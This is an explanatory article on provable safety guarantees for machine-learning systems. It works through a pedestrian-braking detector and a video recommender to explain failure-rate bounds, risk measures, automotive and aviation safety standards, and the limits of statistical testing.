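# Provable guarantees for safe and dependable machine learning

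## What is a guarantee about a learned system?

Machine learning is a way of making software by having a computer fit a program's internal numbers to examples, instead of having a person write the rules. Software made this way detects pedestrians for cars, reads medical scans and chooses videos for people to watch. A provable guarantee for such a system is a proven mathematical statement about how it behaves on stated inputs and under stated assumptions. Guarantees matter most where a failure does harm, but they are hard to get there, in large part because of the way the software is made.

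### Behaviour that comes from data

Take a program that receives an image from a car's camera and reports whether there is a pedestrian in it. Mathematically it is a function f_θ that turns an image x, a long list of pixel values, into an answer. The θ stands for the program's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. To train it, engineers collect images x₁, …, xₙ with correct answers y₁, …, yₙ. They choose a loss function ℓ that measures how wrong an answer is, and run an algorithm that changes θ step by step to bring down the average loss:

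L(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f_θ(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f_θ(xₙ), yₙ)]

The trained model is the function with its final θ. Such a model has millions or billions of parameters, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Engineers cannot read through them to find the gaps in what the model has learned.

An ordinary software component has a written specification, a precise statement of what it must and must not do. For a learned component that detects pedestrians, nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like. The National Academies committee observes that the training examples are the specification, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible image. The model has to interpolate between the examples, and it may do so in ways that no person would choose. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. Racing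 drones trained by trial and error beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but the committee reports that human champions easily outflew them after a small change to the track.

A model with zero loss on its training images can still fail on the next one. Proving anything about new images requires an assumption about where they come from, usually that they are drawn from a probability distribution D, which specifies how likely each possible input is. If the training images, the test images and all future images are independent draws from the same D, then the average error on the test images is a fair estimate of the average error on future images. Most theorems that bound the error on new data make this assumption. The National Academies committee judges that this theory breaks down when the distribution changes, and that the distribution inevitably changes in real applications.

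### Why a high score is not a safety claim

Even when the distribution doesn't change, an average can hide failures in the cases that matter. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents an emergency braking system for a simulated car, along with all of its safety evidence. On 139,526 test images, the system's detector found 99.86% of the pedestrians. It missed 191, and 169 of those were in a group of 778 images in which the pedestrian was partly hidden. It found only 78% of the pedestrians in that group. One written requirement allowed the detector to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. It missed 0.28%, so it easily met the requirement despite its poor performance on partly hidden pedestrians.

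We should expect roughly this from a method that minimises an average. The National Academies committee explains that statistical learning achieves low overall error by trading accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. If the rare cases later become common, the error rate rises. Hospitals run into this when they use an imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients for a different mix of patients, such as military veterans.

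An average also counts every mistake as equal. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make this point about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by operating other software. A success rate gives the same score to an agent that always fails on the same few tasks and to one that fails equally often at random, and it does not distinguish a formatting error from a deleted file. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They left safety out of their combined reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still have a high average.

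### Harm, risk and safety

Safety engineers have a vocabulary for this. The National Academies committee takes its version from *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC Guide 51, 2014), which two international standards bodies wrote for people who draft standards.

- Harm is injury to people or damage to their health, or damage to property or the environment.
- Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is.
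- Tolerable risk is the level of risk that society accepts in a given context.
- Safety is what a system has when its risk is below the tolerable level.

One simple way to compute a system's risk is to sum p_s · e_s · h_s over all situations s = 1, 2, …, where p_s is the probability that the system meets situation s, e_s is the rate at which it fails there, and h_s is the size of the harm when it does. A benchmark score leaves out h_s, and its values of p_s come from whatever images happened to be collected.

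Under these definitions, nothing is absolutely safe. ISO/IEC warn that the public tends to take "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, and they advise writers to name the objective instead, as in "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet". Engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to agree on what risk is tolerable, and the answer differs between commercial and military flights in the same aircraft. A proof can show that a risk is below the agreed threshold, but mathematics doesn't determine what that threshold should be.

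The committee considered only physical harm and excluded purely digital systems such as chatbots. That scope is too narrow for a video recommender, which may make ratings less honest or distort what people come to want. For such systems, harm has to include damage to any other interest that someone has stated clearly enough to measure.

### Two systems to guarantee

The first of two running examples is a pedestrian detector that triggers a car's brakes. A US federal standard requires automatic braking for pedestrians on all new light vehicles (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). Carmakers have until September 2029 to comply, but the Department of Transportation said in March 2026 that it was preparing to amend parts of the rule, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

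Borg and colleagues built a simulated braking system that combines learned components with ordinary code. When a radar picks up an object, ordinary code computes the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, the code passes the latest camera image to a trained pedestrian detector. If the detector reports a pedestrian, a second learned component checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules (for instance, that pedestrians do not fly) provide a last check before the car brakes. The system can cause harm either by missing a pedestrian, though the driver may still brake, or by braking hard unnecessarily, which the driver has almost no chance to counteract.

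The second example is a video recommender that ranks videos by their user ratings. One party may run many fake accounts to raise a video's ranking or lower a rival's, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Suppose a video's score is the average of its ratings, from 1 to 5 stars, and n honest people have rated it. If an attacker adds k fake ratings, the average moves by at most 4k/(n + k) stars, because each fake rating is at most 4 stars from the honest average. Ten fake ratings can therefore move the average by at most 0.04 stars if there are 1,000 honest ratings, and by at most 1.33 stars if there are 20. The guarantee holds in both cases, but it gives very little protection to a new video, which has few honest ratings.

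### What a guarantee has to state

A guarantee has six parts, and if one is missing, the reader cannot tell what has been promised. Both examples can be written out in full, with illustrative figures for the detector.

| Part | Braking detector | Video recommender |
|---|---|---|
| System covered | The trained model with its parameters fixed, and its camera | The rule that averages ratings into scores |
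| Inputs covered | Encounters with one upright pedestrian on a rural road, in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h | Any n honest ratings of a video, plus any ratings from at most k fake accounts |
| Property | The detector reports the pedestrian in at least four of any five consecutive images | The fake ratings move the score by no more than 4k/(n + k) stars |
| Bound | At most 1 encounter in 10,000 violates the property | No violations at all |
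| Confidence level | 95%, over the random draw of test encounters | Not needed, as the proof uses no sample |
| Assumptions | Test encounters and real ones are independent draws from the same distribution | The attacker has no more than k accounts, each rating a video once, and honest people do not change their ratings in response |

The property is the specification in mathematical form, and it is hard to write for perception. The National Academies committee asks how anyone would specify, in terms of pixels, that an image contains a car. Borg and colleagues could avoid this problem because their simulator records where it places each pedestrian. For real roads, the ground truth has to come from human labelers, who make mistakes.

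A property can also be too easy to satisfy. A detector that labels every image "pedestrian" never misses one, and a recommender that ignores all ratings is perfectly resistant to fake accounts. A guarantee against harm therefore also needs a guarantee of usefulness. In the braking case, that would be a limit on how often the car brakes unnecessarily.

Most problems with guarantees come from their assumptions, which a proof cannot enforce. An attacker can open k + 1 accounts even if the guarantee only covers k, and the weather can change even if a statistical theorem only holds when it stays the same.

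### Three forms

Write φ(x, f(x)) for the statement that the system f behaves as specified on input x. The strictest kind of guarantee covers every input in a set S:

for all x in S, φ(x, f(x)) holds.

It doesn't require a probability distribution over the inputs, and it holds without exception. The recommender's bound has this form, which suits a setting where an attacker picks the inputs, since it makes little sense to assign probabilities to the attacker's choices.

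The detector's guarantee has a different form. It allows some failures, but limits their probability:

Pr[φ(x, f(x)) holds] ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from D.

Here δ is the failure rate, the probability that the system fails on the next input. Testers do not know D and have only a sample from it, so they also need a second probability, called the confidence level. This is the chance, over the random draw of the test data, that the bound they compute is true. The National Academies committee gives an example of the probabilistic form from image recognition, where a method called conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels instead of a single label, with a guarantee that the true label is in the set with probability 0.99.

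A third form limits the average over time. Let v_t be 1 if the system violates the specification at step t and 0 if it does not. Then the guarantee is

(v₁ + v₂ + … + v_T) / T ≤ ε.

Some algorithms that keep learning during use can achieve bounds of this kind for any sequence of inputs, even one that an opponent designs, so no distribution is needed. But the bound leaves the timing open. Take ε = 0.001 and a camera that delivers ten images a second. Over a million images, or about 28 hours of driving, the guarantee permits 1,000 misses, and they may all come in a row. That is 100 seconds of blindness. Borg and colleagues guarded against something similar with a requirement on short sequences. In 99% of runs of five consecutive images, the detector was to miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. (They then checked their results against a looser limit, 3% of runs, though the measured 0.24%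 clears both.)

A guarantee for every input in S implies the other two, with δ = 0 and ε = 0, as long as the inputs stay inside S. Neither of the other two implies a guarantee for every input. A system with a small δ can still fail every time on one kind of pedestrian, if such pedestrians are rare.

### Four meanings of "99.9% safe"

Suppose a manufacturer describes its braking system as 99.9% safe. The claim could mean any of the following:

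- The detector is right on 99.9% of images. At ten images a second it is then wrong once every 100 seconds on average. That hardly matters if the errors are scattered, because the next image arrives a tenth of a second later, but it matters a great deal if they fall on the same person.
- The car brakes in time in 99.9% of the encounters that would otherwise end in a collision. If a fleet has 10,000 such encounters a year, it hits ten people.
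- Testers divided the driving conditions into 1,000 scenarios and the car passed 999. It may fail the last one every time, and the harm depends on how common that scenario is.
- The testers are 99.9% confident that the failure rate is below some limit, which the manufacturer has not mentioned. The limit could be one in ten.

The phrase is, if anything, worse for the recommender, because even if fake accounts leave 99.9% of the rankings untouched, the remaining 0.1% could be for exactly the videos the attacker set out to promote.

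### Restricting the domain or generalising across it

Whether such guarantees are achievable depends heavily on the set of inputs. According to *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, who chaired the National Academies committee, said that safety engineers restrict the domain until they can reach the performance they need, whereas machine-learning researchers try to build a model that generalises across all environments. Another member, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, added that machine-learning researchers have mostly looked at average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. The committee compares 97.0% accuracy on a standard image benchmark with a common requirement of one error in a billion, and concludes that existing learning methods alone cannot close the gap.

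Of the six parts, a safety engineer writes down the inputs first. These are usually called the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work. In machine learning, the domain is often only implied by the range of the training or test data, so benchmark scores are typically reported without specifying the inputs (the second row of the table).

Restricting the domain limits what a guarantee covers. The domain that Borg and colleagues chose has a single-lane road through green fields, an overhead sun, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright, so a person lying on the road is outside it. They chose such ideal conditions so that they could finish a complete safety argument, and the argument was still large. Christensen, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) say in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that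 describing the conditions for real roads is extremely challenging, although certification in many fields depends on such descriptions. Roads are also an open world, where new kinds of vehicle and obstacle appear even inside the domain.

The car must also detect when it has left the domain, and the National Academies committee points out that a check for fog or darkness may itself rely on a learned component that makes errors. Those errors can greatly weaken the guarantee. Suppose a car fails on one trip in a million inside its domain, leaves the domain on one trip in a hundred, and misses one in a hundred of these departures. Then one trip in 10,000 takes place partly without a guarantee, which is a hundred times the proven failure rate.

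## How can the risk of a learned system be stated precisely?

Stating the risk of a learned system requires its failure rate in each situation, how often it meets that situation, and how much harm a failure does there. Safety engineers do this by grading hazards, reliability theorists by computing a probability of failure per use, and financial mathematicians by looking at the worst part of a distribution of losses. The same braking detector can look good under one method and bad under another.

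### Grading hazards

Safety engineers consider possible harms before they consider data. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems* (Dietterich, 2025) describes the usual steps for an automated truck on a freeway. Engineers define the operational design domain, list scenarios such as another vehicle cutting in from the left, and work out what could result, such as a rear collision or the truck leaving the road. They estimate the severity and probability of each harm and set an acceptable level of risk, which is one death in 100 million hours in this example. They then design the system and divide the requirements among its parts.

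ISO 26262, the car industry's main safety standard for electronics, grades the risk of each hazard. Engineers score severity from S1 to S3, exposure from E1 to E4 (how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter) and controllability from C1 to C3 (how hard it is for the people involved to avoid the harm). The standard combines these scores in a table, which is equivalent to adding the three digits. A total of 7 gives automotive safety integrity level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C, and 10 gives D, the strictest. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

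In an illustrative scoring of the braking system, hard braking for no reason could be S2, E4 and C3, because there is often a car close behind and its driver can do little. The scores add up to 9, which is level C. A missed pedestrian could be S3, E2 and C2, because people rarely step out on a rural road and most drivers would still brake. Those scores add up to 7, which is level A. The failure more likely to kill gets the lower grade because its score is based on the assumption that the driver will usually catch it. Without a driver, C2 becomes C3 and the grade rises to B.

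An integrity level mostly determines how strict the reviews, tests and backup mechanisms have to be. It also limits the rate of random hardware faults, to 10⁻⁸ per hour for level D. It does not limit how often intact software may give a wrong answer, and such errors are most of the risk for a learned component.

### Failure without malfunction

Borg and colleagues' detector missed partly hidden pedestrians even though the hardware worked and the program ran exactly the computation that its developers had loaded. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, call the causes of such failures functional insufficiencies and consider them the crucial gap in using learned components legitimately. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, divides them into insufficient specifications, such as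 a scenario nobody thought of, and insufficient implementations, such as a sensor that sees poorly in certain weather.

Four standards for road vehicles cover different parts of the problem:

| Standard | What it covers | Example from the braking system |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions, including hardware faults and programming errors | A memory fault corrupts the network's parameters |
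| ISO 21448 | Hazards from a system that works as built but has an inadequate specification or performance | The detector misses a partly hidden pedestrian |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The development of AI components: their safety requirements, data, training, testing and monitoring | The training images contain too few partly hidden pedestrians |
| UL 4600 | The safety case (a structured argument with evidence) for a vehicle that drives without human supervision | The manufacturer has to argue that the whole car is acceptably safe, detector included |

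None of the four standards sets a maximum miss rate for a pedestrian detector. Bensalem and colleagues complained in 2023 that existing standards offered high-level principles and left the concrete methods to interpretation. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, describes the development process in much more detail, but manufacturers still have to set their own targets.

### One in a billion

Aviation regulators limit the probability of each possible catastrophic failure to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. They derived this limit from the historical accident rate. Serious accidents used to occur about once in a million flight hours, and the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them, or about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them.

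The limit applies to functions of the aircraft, such as flight control, but software is not assigned a failure rate. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, grades programs by the consequences of their failure and prescribes stricter development for the higher grades, but under the standard, reaching a grade does not imply any particular failure rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports, citing a 2011 source, that no commercial crash on record has come from a failure in software certified this way. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight-control software did what its specification required, using data from a faulty sensor. So software can meet a full written specification and still contribute to a disaster, and a learned detector doesn't have a full specification.

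### Weighting errors by use

Reliability theory can give a learned component a failure rate directly. Let f(x) be the network's answer to input x, y(x) the correct answer, and p(x) the probability that x comes up in use. Engineers call p the operational profile. Bensalem and colleagues weight each error by it:

G(f) = Σ 1[f(x) ≠ y(x)] · p(x), summed over all inputs x

The term 1[…] is 1 when the network is wrong and 0 when it is right. Learning theorists call G the generalisation error. It also equals the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a system fails on a random use. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, uses this measure.

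The formula shows how much a test score depends on the mix of images. Borg and colleagues' detector missed 21.7% of the partly hidden pedestrians and about 0.016% of the others. The partly hidden ones made up 0.56% of the test images, so the overall miss rate was 0.14%. On a street full of parked cars, they might make up 20%. The same detector would then miss 0.20 × 21.7% + 0.80 × 0.016% ≈ 4.4% of pedestrians, about 32 times the rate in the test.

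For a car, however, a demand is a whole encounter, not a single image, and some errors do far more harm than others. To turn G into a risk, we must let x stand for an encounter and multiply each error by its harm.

Bensalem and colleagues split G into three parts:

G(f) = [G(f) − G_F] + [G_F − G\*] + G\*

G_F is the lowest error that any network with the same architecture could reach, and G\* is the lowest error that any classifier could reach. The difference G − G_F is called the estimation error, G_F − G\* is the approximation error, and G\* is the Bayes error. Suppose the detector errs on 0.14% of images, the best network with its architecture would err on 0.05%, and no classifier could get below 0.02% because a distant pedestrian covers so few pixels that even human labelers disagree. Then imperfect training accounts for 0.09 percentage points, the architecture for 0.03, and the images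 themselves for 0.02. Training cannot remove the Bayes error, though a sharper camera might. Engineers could use this split to see where there is room to improve, but they usually can't measure it because testing estimates only G.

Even G requires the operational profile, which nobody knows in full. Dietterich proposes simulating it. Engineers fit a model P(s) of normal operation, including the behaviour of other road users, and then sample situations from another distribution Q(s) in which dangerous ones are far more common. They multiply each harmful outcome by P(s)/Q(s) to correct for this oversampling. In an example with a runway detector for aircraft, only 0.6% of ordinary random samples were failures. A targeted search found failures in 57.2% of its samples, and the corrected estimate of the failure probability was 0.58%. The accuracy of such an estimate depends on the accuracy of the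 simulator and of P.

### From the detector to the car

A bound on the detector's errors isn't yet a bound for the car. Bensalem and colleagues propose to write the car's requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold over time. One such statement might be that whenever a pedestrian is in the car's path, the car starts to brake within half a second. Wherever the statement refers to a pedestrian, it would carry a statistical guarantee from the detector:

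Pr[error rate ≤ δ] > 1 − α

Here δ is the failure rate and 1 − α is the confidence level. They accept a statistical bound because they consider a guarantee without exceptions infeasible in such uncertain environments.

The error rate can be an average over all possible images or apply only to images like the current one. Bensalem and colleagues say the average is sufficient if perception failures are unrelated to failures elsewhere in the car. Otherwise they recommend a bound for the current image. For example, if the camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the radar independently does the same, both miss one in a million. But if heavy rain causes all the misses of both, they fail together once in 1,000. The JRC accepts multiplying failure rates only if the system's architecture gives grounds for assuming some independence.

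To get a bound for the current image, Bensalem and colleagues add a runtime monitor, a program that checks each input while the system is in use. The monitor groups past inputs by similarity, encloses each group in a box, and records whether the network was right on the inputs in that box. It accepts a new image that falls in a box where the network was right and rejects one that falls in a box where it was wrong. The past examples in a box yield a bound on the error rate inside it, and a separate test bounds the chance that a future image falls outside all the boxes. Bensalem and colleagues left combining these bounds to future work, so the proposal does not yet provide a guarantee for the detector or the car.

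### The mean and the tail

The probability of failure on demand and expected harm are both averages. Expected harm is the sum of each outcome's probability times its harm. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define AI risk as expected harm and emphasise that it depends on where and how people use the system, so the same detector can have different risks in two towns.

Expected harm can be the same for systems that fail in very different ways. Measure the harm of each pedestrian encounter in arbitrary units, and compare two detectors:

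- Detector A brakes slightly late in 10% of encounters and does 1 unit of harm each time.
- Detector B fails completely in 0.1% of encounters and does 100 units of harm each time.

Both average 0.1 units per encounter. Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, tells them apart. It is the average loss in the worst cases, where the worst cases are a chosen share 1 − β of the total. Rockafellar and Uryasev gave a general formula for it in 2000, where L is the loss in a random case:

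CVaR_β(L) = min over c of { c + E[max(L − c, 0)] / (1 − β) }

If the loss varies continuously, the best c is the loss that only a share 1 − β of cases exceed. For the two detectors, the formula gives these values:

| Encounters included | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| All (the ordinary average) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Worst 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Worst 1% | 1 | 10 |
| Worst 0.1% | 1 | 100 |

A simple percentile would be misleading here. Detector B's 99th-percentile loss is 0 because 99.9% of its encounters end without harm, while detector A's is 1, so B looks safer.

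Conditional value at risk has practical drawbacks. It depends heavily on β, and at the worst 10% the two detectors still look identical. Estimating it also takes a lot of data, because a figure for the worst 0.1% uses only one encounter in 1,000. Like expected harm, it requires someone to decide how many minor injuries are as bad as one death.

### Fixing the limit before measuring

Levy and Perl object that laws require acceptable risk without specifying what is acceptable or how to check it. They propose a two-stage certificate. A public authority first fixes an acceptable failure probability δ and the range of disturbances that the system has to withstand. The developer then tests whether the system's failure probability stays below δ. They compare δ to a speed limit, under which society also implicitly accepts some accidents.

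For the test, they use a method called RoMA, which Levy and Katz developed in 2021. It takes one image, makes many randomly disturbed copies, and records for each copy the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability that a copy exceeds a failure threshold t is

p = 1 − Φ((t − μ)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A statistical test checks the scores for normality. If they fail, the method transforms them and tests again. An extension called gRoMA repeats this for many images of one category, averages the results, and adds an error margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average strays from the true one.

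RoMA is fast and needs no access to the network's parameters. Levy and Perl cite a comparison on 300-neuron networks for aircraft collision avoidance, which are small enough for a program to compute the exact share of failures. RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact values and took under 16 minutes. Exact counting took hours, and on slightly larger networks it did not finish within a 24-hour limit.

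The weak point is the normality assumption, which often fails for language models when the disturbances are typing errors. In one such test, RoMA still came close, with robustness estimates of 94.44% and 93.94% against true values of 94.61% and 93.84%. But the second estimate is too high by 0.1 percentage points, which is a million times the probability of 10⁻⁹ that Levy and Perl want to certify. Under a normal distribution, an event with that probability lies six standard deviations from the mean, and a few thousand samples are too few to check whether the curve still fits that far out.

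Their case study is an emergency braking system with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. They divide the limit among sun glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, weighted by exposure:

ω₁ · δ₁ + ω₂ · δ₂ + ω₃ · δ₃ ≤ δ

If glare is present 5% of the time, scratches 1% and noise always, the separate limits could be 4 × 10⁻⁹, 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which adds up to exactly 10⁻⁹. Levy and Perl call the study a proof of concept. It reports no measurements of an actual detector, and anyone who tried to carry it out would run into serious problems:

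- The limit is per hour, but gRoMA produces a probability per disturbed image. At ten images a second there are 36,000 images in an hour, and the case study has no rule for converting one into the other.
- gRoMA starts from images that the detector classifies correctly, so it measures how often a disturbance spoils a right answer. Pedestrians whom the detector misses anyway, like many of the partly hidden ones, do not count.
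- Glare on a scratched lens could blind a camera that copes with either alone. The JRC warns that simply adding up residual risks can lead to wrong conclusions.
- With Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ images.

Levy and Perl concede that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic region of failures and so certify an unsafe system. They also exclude deliberate attacks, which makes the method a poor fit for a recommender, where the owner of the fake accounts chooses the inputs. Publishing δ and the domain before testing would still work with a better test than RoMA.

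### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a risk management process and an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but it sets no failure rate. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) describes a July 2026 amendment that delayed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products, which gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Cars and aircraft mostly fall under the law of their own sectors, and recommenders under platform law.

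The EU has had a separate regulation for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The 2022 text requires them to be free of unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services, and it leaves the manufacturer to define the acceptance criteria. A footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative limit. The JRC explains that this figure comes from aggregate accident data and doesn't account for how well careful drivers perform. The limit is probably lenient, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

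A limit on the vehicle's risk can be converted into a limit on the detector's miss rate. Suppose a driverless car has to brake for a pedestrian once in 1,000 hours, one miss in ten is fatal, and missed pedestrians may account for a tenth of the vehicle's limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Then the miss rate p per encounter has to satisfy 10⁻³ × 0.1 × p ≤ 10⁻⁸, so p can be at most one in 10,000.

The same regulation is much stricter about individual scenarios. At up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something obstructs the view of the pedestrian, the car must reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. Like a guarantee for every input in a set, these rules allow no exceptions, but the authorities can check them only through selected tests.

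The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and monitor their vehicles in use, and the automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) adds that the rules call for a safety case but don't prescribe fixed test procedures. The rules cover only systems that let the driver stop watching the road, so they would apply to the pedestrian detector in a self-driving car but not in a car where it only assists the driver. "Competent" implies some accident rate, but the rules don't rely on a single performance figure, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) noted of the draft.

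The European aviation regulator EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and expects them to maintain the current level of safety, which for catastrophic failures is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), the proposal prepares for AI that assists people or works alongside them, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to individual fields of aviation.

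### Should regulators set a number?

Levy and Perl argue for a numerical limit mainly on grounds of accountability. Every deployed system has a failure rate that someone has accepted, at present usually the developer. A public limit lets the people affected contest that choice, prevents the developer from moving the threshold after seeing the results, and lets anyone repeat the test. A requirement of "no unreasonable risk" is much harder to fail, especially when the manufacturer defines what is unreasonable.

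However, the data needed to produce a good number are poor. The JRC notes that crash databases record severity in different ways, contain few of the worst events, and are hard to break down by the conditions in which a particular car will drive. A number can also distract from hazards that nobody has counted, and Levy and Perl accept that a badly chosen domain would lead to certificates for compliance with a flawed metric. If the limit is too low to verify by testing, companies will have to rely on assumptions to show that they meet it. For these reasons, the JRC recommends combining quantitative estimates with qualitative arguments, and a safety case can include both.

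A numerical limit seems easiest to defend for the whole vehicle, because deaths per hour can be counted and a large fleet will eventually show whether it meets the limit. A legal limit for the detector alone would be harder to defend. The figure of one in 10,000 above would become one in 1,000 where the car had to brake for pedestrians a tenth as often, and it would change again if a radar caught some of the camera's misses.

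## How small a failure rate can testing and driving records establish?

A large fleet's driving record will eventually show whether the fleet meets a limit on deaths per hour, but for a strict limit this can take longer than the fleet is in service. A short calculation for a system that has not failed yet gives the time needed.

### A clean record

Let p be the probability that a braking system fails in an encounter with a pedestrian. If encounters are independent, the probability of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the p at which their clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

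(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, testers can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/n. If the rate were higher, they would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. The 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996) rounded up. For 99% confidence, it becomes 4.6.

To show that a detector fails in at most one encounter in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 encounters without a failure. A car that has to brake for a pedestrian once in 1,000 hours would take 30 million hours to collect them. Testers can stage encounters much faster on a track, but then the bound applies only to staged encounters. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 encounters, and two failures raise it to about 63,000.

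In the formula, n is the number of independent trials. A camera takes ten images a second of the same pedestrian, and a detector that misses the pedestrian in one image will probably do so in the next. So 30,000 images from 600 encounters provide little more evidence than 600 independent trials, which support an upper limit of one in 200 on the failure rate.

### One in a billion

The same rule applies to hours of operation. Showing that a system fails less than 10⁻⁹ times per hour takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 34 years, and their software could not change during that time.

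Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written for NASA, calculated how long testers would wait, on average, for the first failure of a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission. The wait would be 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

They also checked whether engineers could shorten testing by repeatedly running a program until it fails, fixing the bug, and extrapolating the trend in the failure rate. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the target is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. Even if the trend continued perfectly, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take hundreds of thousands of years.

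Systems that rarely act need less test time. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target is 1.3 years. Testing at that speed saves no time for a camera that delivers ten images a second, because it only matches the rate of normal use.

In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) reached a similar conclusion from real debugging records. In one command-and-control system, increasing the amount of testing nearly 12-fold increased the mean time between failures only 3.7-fold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the rest take longer to find because they rarely cause failures. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.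 They concluded that nobody had a way to validate such extreme reliability in complex software. The target is not excessive, though, because even at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

These calculations treat the software as a black box, so they apply unchanged to a neural network. Establishing a failure rate below the limit requires either an extra assumption, such as normality in RoMA, or evidence about the program's internals.

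### Bounds that reuse the training data

The 3/n rule is tight because it is specific to failures that testers count, and none occurred. Hoeffding's inequality is more general. With n independent cases and confidence 1 − α, it gives

true average ≤ observed average + √(ln(1/α) / (2n))

For 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's margin is 1.2 percentage points. The 3/n rule gives 0.03%, 40 times smaller. Hoeffding's margin is wider because it has to hold even for a system that fails half the time, when chance variation is largest, and it doesn't shrink when failures are rare. But it also works for any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of a pedestrian's outline that the detector finds.

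Both bounds need data that played no part in making the model. Training selects parameters because they do well on the training images, so a low error there proves little. One remedy is a bound that holds at once for every model that training could have produced. Such results are called PAC bounds, for "probably approximately correct". If there are M possible models, the simplest one is

true error ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln(1/α)) / (2n))

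The ln M term is needed because training chooses one model from M possible ones. For a network with a million 32-bit parameters, M is 2 to the power of 32 million. With 100,000 training images, the margin is then 10.5. Learning theorists call such a bound vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1 anyway.

PAC-Bayes bounds make the penalty depend on the model that training actually finds. Engineers fix a prior P before they see the data. P is a probability distribution over models and gives more weight to the ones they consider plausible. Training then leads to another distribution, Q. McAllester's bound, in a common form, is

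L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/α)) / (2n))

L(Q) is the average true error of models drawn from Q, and L̂(Q) is their average training error. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much Q differs from P. With 100,000 training images, a training error of 2% and a divergence of 500, the margin added to the training error is 5 percentage points, so the average true error is at most 7% with 95% confidence. If the divergence is 50,000 instead, the bound is 52%.

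For a single model, the divergence is roughly 0.69 times the number of bits needed to describe the model in a code fixed in advance. A divergence of 500 allows about 720 bits, or 90 characters of plain text. Researchers keep large models within such limits by treating the pretrained model as given and encoding only what fine-tuning changed.

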